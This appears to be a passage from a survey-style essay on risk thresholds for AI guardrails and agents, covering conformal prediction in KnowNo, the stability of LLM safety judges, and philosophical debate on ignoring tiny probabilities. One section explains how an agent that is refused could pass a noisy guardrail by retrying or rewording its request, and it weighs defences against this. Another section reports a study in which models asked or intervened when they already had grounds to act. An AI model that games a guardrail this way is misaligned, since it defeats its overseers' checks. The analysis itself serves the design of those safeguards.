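A log-odds threshold allows larger percentage-point increases in risk when a harm is already likely than when it is rare. In the last row, the guardrail releases a prediction that adds ten percentage points of risk. A designer could prevent this with a lower threshold, but small increases would still add up. With a threshold of 0.1, 23 releases just below it can together raise the risk from 0.1% to almost 1%.

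The 2026 paper therefore sets a separate ceiling on the risk added by the whole deployment. The guardrail does not enforce this ceiling directly. Bengio and colleagues assume that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay below it, and argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that exceeds it, because that would take many coordinated errors that training does not reward. The argument is theoretical and depends on assumptions about training that are hard to check.

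Two of their precautions resemble remedies from control engineering. They set the threshold for each release conservatively to allow for errors in the estimate, which is a form of constraint tightening. They also note that withholding must be the safe choice. It often is for a system that answers questions, but an agent needs a conservative default action for when the guardrail rejects its plan.

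### Asking a person for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) made a person the default. Their system, KnowNo, lets a robot follow spoken or written instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave". If there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the instruction is ambiguous and the wrong choice is dangerous. KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
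2. The model chooses among the five by predicting a letter. The probabilities it assigns to the letters serve as scores.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person picks the right one or halts the robot if none is right.

The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds from examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. In the simplest version, a target success rate of 85% requires a cutoff that the correct option reaches in 341 of the 400. The method does not require the scores to be accurate probabilities, but new situations have to come from the same distribution as the examples, and the person asked for help has to answer correctly. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, in place of the main model, PaLM-2L, KnowNo still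 met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

A small change in a score can switch the robot between acting and asking. With a cutoff of 0.10, scores of 0.91 and 0.09 make it act, and scores of 0.89 and 0.11 make it ask. A confident wrong choice is a more serious mistake than an unnecessary question.

Ren and colleagues also give a guarantee for tasks with several steps. The chance of failure grows over a task, as it did for the cart driving alongside the line, so they calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by its lowest-scoring correct step. They tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew, with a target success rate of 75%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds up the scores of the best options until the total passes a threshold, which Ren and colleagues tuned so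 that the method's planning success matched KnowNo's.

| Method | Task success | Steps with a request for help | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The robot met its target within the uncertainty of 50 trials, but it needed a person's help in almost every trial. Later methods aim to ask for help less often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options reach the cutoff, and reports lower help rates than the methods it was compared with. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, asks a second language model first and turns to a person only if more than one option remains on both models' lists.

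KnowNo's cutoff applies to the choice of a step, so a robot can still fail while carrying out the right one. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar cutoff to models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. It calibrates the threshold for asking for help on complete runs of the task, so the measured risk is the failure rate of the whole task. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the statistical assumption behind conformal prediction is less plausible in sequential tasks.

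A well-calibrated cutoff also does not ensure that a request for help is useful. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on pairs of cases that differed in whether an intervention was necessary. The models could recognise when a request needed clarification, but they often asked or intervened when they already had good grounds to act. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) compares 14 ways of estimating an agent's uncertainty and finds that help is not always most useful at the step where the agent makes its mistake.

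### How much the estimates vary

A language model can state a probability in words, or a program can read it from the model's next-token probabilities. Repeating the same question usually gives similar answers. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) averages all the numbers a model might give, weighted by their token probabilities, and reports that forecasts stayed within 1% of each other across runs. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) requested each of 6,075 forecasts three times and found that about 4% of the variance was between repeated answers to the same case. The rest was between cases.

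Despite this consistency, decisions near a cutoff can change when the same case is answered twice. If the forecasts and their errors are roughly Gaussian, two answers to the same case have a correlation of 0.96. With a cutoff in the middle of the range, the two answers fall on opposite sides about 9% of the time. If the cutoff flags the highest 1% of cases, about 30% of the flagged cases would not be flagged on a second try.

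Studies of language models as judges suggest the same. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reran a safety judge three times and found almost the same average scores. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that rerunning a judge changed its overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, but the individual verdicts, which a guardrail depends on, were less stable. The judge in that study compared pairs of answers, however, and safety verdicts may vary more or less.

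Switching judges affects results more than rerunning the same judge. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, a different judge moved the overall score by up to four points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gave about 350 safety prompts to six widely used models, which often disagreed about the same input.

Changing the standard a model applies has a much larger effect than rewording a question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a robustness score of 0.986 for rewordings of the question that asks for an answer, and 0.913 for rewordings of the question that asks for the model's confidence. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety rubric with a lenient one, and between 32.0% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. Almost all of them changed from unsafe to safe, as they should. A designer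 who writes the rubric therefore sets much of the effective cutoff, even if the number stays the same.

An estimate can also be stable and wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five models on ten-choice questions, and they answered 16% to 29% correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and a very different phrasing shifted that confidence by less than 10 points for four of the five. Stronger models may be better calibrated, since these did poorly on the questions. Averaging repeated answers can't remove an error that all the answers share, but calibration on known cases, as in KnowNo, can correct for it.

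### Repeated attempts and repeated risks

An agent that is refused permission can often try again. Suppose the limit is 1% and an action's true risk is 1.16%. Each risk estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, about the same as the error from the storeroom robot's 1,000 simulations. The action then passes about 30% of the time. If the agent can ask ten times, the action passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

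The next table compares ways to prevent this. The last column shows the downside of each when the action is acceptable, with a true risk of 0.5%.

| Rule | Risky action passes within ten tries | Acceptable action passes on the first try |
|---|---|---|
| New estimate each time, cutoff 1% | 97% | 95% |
| New estimate each time, cutoff 0.5% | 13% | 50% |
| Cutoff 1%, then 0.5% after a refusal | 38% | 95% |
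| A refusal is final | 30% | 95% |
| One decision on the average of ten estimates | 5% | almost 100% |

Constraint tightening, in the second row, also blocks half of the acceptable actions. Hysteresis, in the third, removes much of the problem without affecting the first try. Averaging works best here, but only because the errors are independent. If the judge makes a systematic error, all ten estimates share it and averaging can't remove it.

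The agent may also get a request approved more often than it would by chance. If it rewords the request until one version passes, it selects for errors in the estimate. Particle Control had a similar problem, producing paths that fitted its samples but failed far more often than the limit allowed. A refusal is final only if the guardrail identifies a reworded request as the same action.

Risks add up even when each estimate is accurate. If an agent takes 100 independent actions with a 0.9% risk each, every action meets a 1% limit, but the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. A 1% limit on the whole task would allow an average of about 0.01% per action, and the guardrail would have to track how much of the 1% remains, as in the cargo boat's journey.

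Such small limits are hard to enforce. An estimate with an error of 0.3 percentage points is too imprecise to separate a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids having to estimate each action's risk, but it requires more examples as the limit falls. With 400 examples, conformal prediction cannot guarantee a failure rate below 1/401, or about 0.25%, unless the robot asks for help every time. A limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 examples.

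Researchers have tested several of these remedies on agents. KnowNo and the 2026 work on vision-language-action models both use a limit for the whole task. In the bandit experiment, a small α acted as constraint tightening and prevented most explosions but also eliminated most of the reward. KnowNo and the bandit's guardrails use a single cutoff, without hysteresis.

Researchers have also tested fallbacks, but in settings where stopping is easy. A robot arm can wait for an answer, and the bandit's episode ends when the guardrail rejects every action. An agent moving a company's records to a new server may reach a point where stopping leaves both copies incomplete and continuing exceeds the limit. The reactor had the same problem at temperatures above 10.3, and the remedy was to avoid any step that could lead to such a state. For the agent, this would mean checking before each action that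 it could still stop safely afterwards.

### Treating unlikely outcomes as impossible

A harm limit blocks actions whose risk is too high, while a rule that ignores negligible probabilities leaves very unlikely outcomes out of the calculation. Suppose a decision maker calculates expected value but treats any outcome with a probability below one in a million as impossible. A prize of a billion then adds 1,010 to the expected value if its probability is 1.01 in a million, but nothing if its probability is 0.99 in a million.

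The jump equals the cutoff multiplied by the prize, so it is 1,000 for a prize of a billion and a million for a prize of a trillion. It has no upper limit, and the same holds if the outcome is a loss. In the storeroom, the cost at the switch rose by 15 however bad a collision would be, because the jump was the difference in cost between two routes.

The decision also depends on how outcomes are grouped. Suppose a bet pays a billion if either a red or a blue ticket is drawn, each with a probability of 0.505 in a million. The bet is worth 1,010 if the decision maker counts this as one outcome, but nothing if they count it as two, because each is then below the cutoff. Similarly, a thousand different accidents, each with a probability of 0.5 in a million, add up to a risk of about 0.05%, but the rule ignores all of them.

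Merging outcomes of equal value solves the problem for the tickets, but not if one ticket pays a single coin more than the other. A better fix, often called tail discounting, ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores the worst and best millionth of the total probability. A 1.01-in-a-million chance of a billion then counts as 10, because only the probability above the cutoff is included. The value rises gradually from zero as the probability passes the cutoff, and splitting the prize into two tickets doesn't change it. Like smoothing, this removes the jump, but the decision maker still ignores some outcomes however much is at stake.

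### Defenders and critics of the rule

The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds that for any decision there is some probability so small that a rational person need not consider outcomes less likely than that. He argues that practical decisions never require infinite precision, just as an engineer only has to build a part to within a tolerance. The cutoff can differ between decisions, and people are allowed but not required to ignore outcomes below it.

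Bradley Monton argues for a stronger version, in which people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, because otherwise they can ruin themselves on long shots. One of his examples is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and a person who maximises expected value should pay any price to play. With a cutoff of one in a million, only the first 19 lengths count and the game is worth 19.

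Yoaav Isaacs objects that Smith's rule must permit arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards if it is to respect basic dominance reasoning. Someone who earns one cent each time they accept a 0.9 in a million risk of death would earn at most 10,000 dollars over a million rounds and have a 59% chance of dying, yet the rule ignores the risk every time. The agent's 100 actions raise the same problem, with a larger risk and fewer repetitions.

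Smith replied to Isaacs by questioning whether the infinite decisions in Isaacs's argument are legitimate and by denying that the implication is unacceptable. For a finite series, a defender of the rule can also apply the cutoff to the whole series, since 59% is not negligible. Like a task-wide limit, this is difficult because the person has to know in advance which choices belong to the series.

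Petra Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to them but together leave them worse off. Suppose tickets L and S are valid only if a first draw succeeds, which has a 25% chance. L then gives a 2 in a million chance of a billion, and S gives 1,000 for certain.

| | Value of L | Value of S |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, with a cutoff of one in a million | 0 | 250 |
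| After a successful draw, with the same cutoff | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Before the draw, the chance of the billion is only 0.5 in a million, so the holder of L ignores it and pays 10 to exchange L for S. If the draw succeeds, they pay another 10 to change back, so they end up with the ticket they started with and have lost 20. If the draw fails, they have lost 10 for nothing. Without the cutoff, L is worth 500 before the draw, and they would keep it.

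This is time inconsistency, as with the cargo boat. A person can avoid the money pump by foreseeing the second exchange and refusing the first, or by sticking to a plan and refusing the second. Kosonen examines several such escapes and concludes that the money pump still counts against the rule. Judging every probability from the start of the plan would also remove the inconsistency, but almost any specific event would count as negligible if the start were early enough.

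Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas give an argument that also affects the rule's critics. Start with a certain reward and repeatedly offer a trade that multiplies the reward by a thousand and lowers its probability by 1% of its current value. Each trade seems worth taking. After 1,375 trades, however, the person has swapped a certainty for a chance of less than one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must have one of three faults:

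- It is reckless, and recommends giving up any sure reward for a tiny chance of an enormous one.
- It is timid, and at some point permits refusing an arbitrarily large gain because of a tiny extra risk.
- It denies that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

A rule with a cutoff is timid. In this example it rejects the last trade, which lowers the probability from 1.006 to 0.996 in a million. Plain expected value, with no upper limit on an outcome's value, is reckless, so defenders of the cutoff can reply that their critics have to accept a fault too. But a theory in which value levels off as rewards grow is also timid, and it has no sudden jump.

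*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a weaker requirement than maximising expected value. An option is impermissible only if another stochastically dominates it, meaning the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance for some level. Neither a sure 1,000 nor a tiny chance of a billion dominates the other, so on their own either choice is permissible. But if the decision maker's overall situation is already uncertain, adding each option to that uncertainty can make one of them dominate. The decision maker then has to stay close to maximising expected value when the probabilities are moderate and the rewards modest, but has much more freedom with very small probabilities of very large rewards.

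The theory therefore permits people to ignore some very unlikely outcomes, but it gives no general cutoff. How unlikely an outcome must be before they can ignore it depends on the size of the more likely rewards and on how uncertain the rest of the decision maker's situation is.
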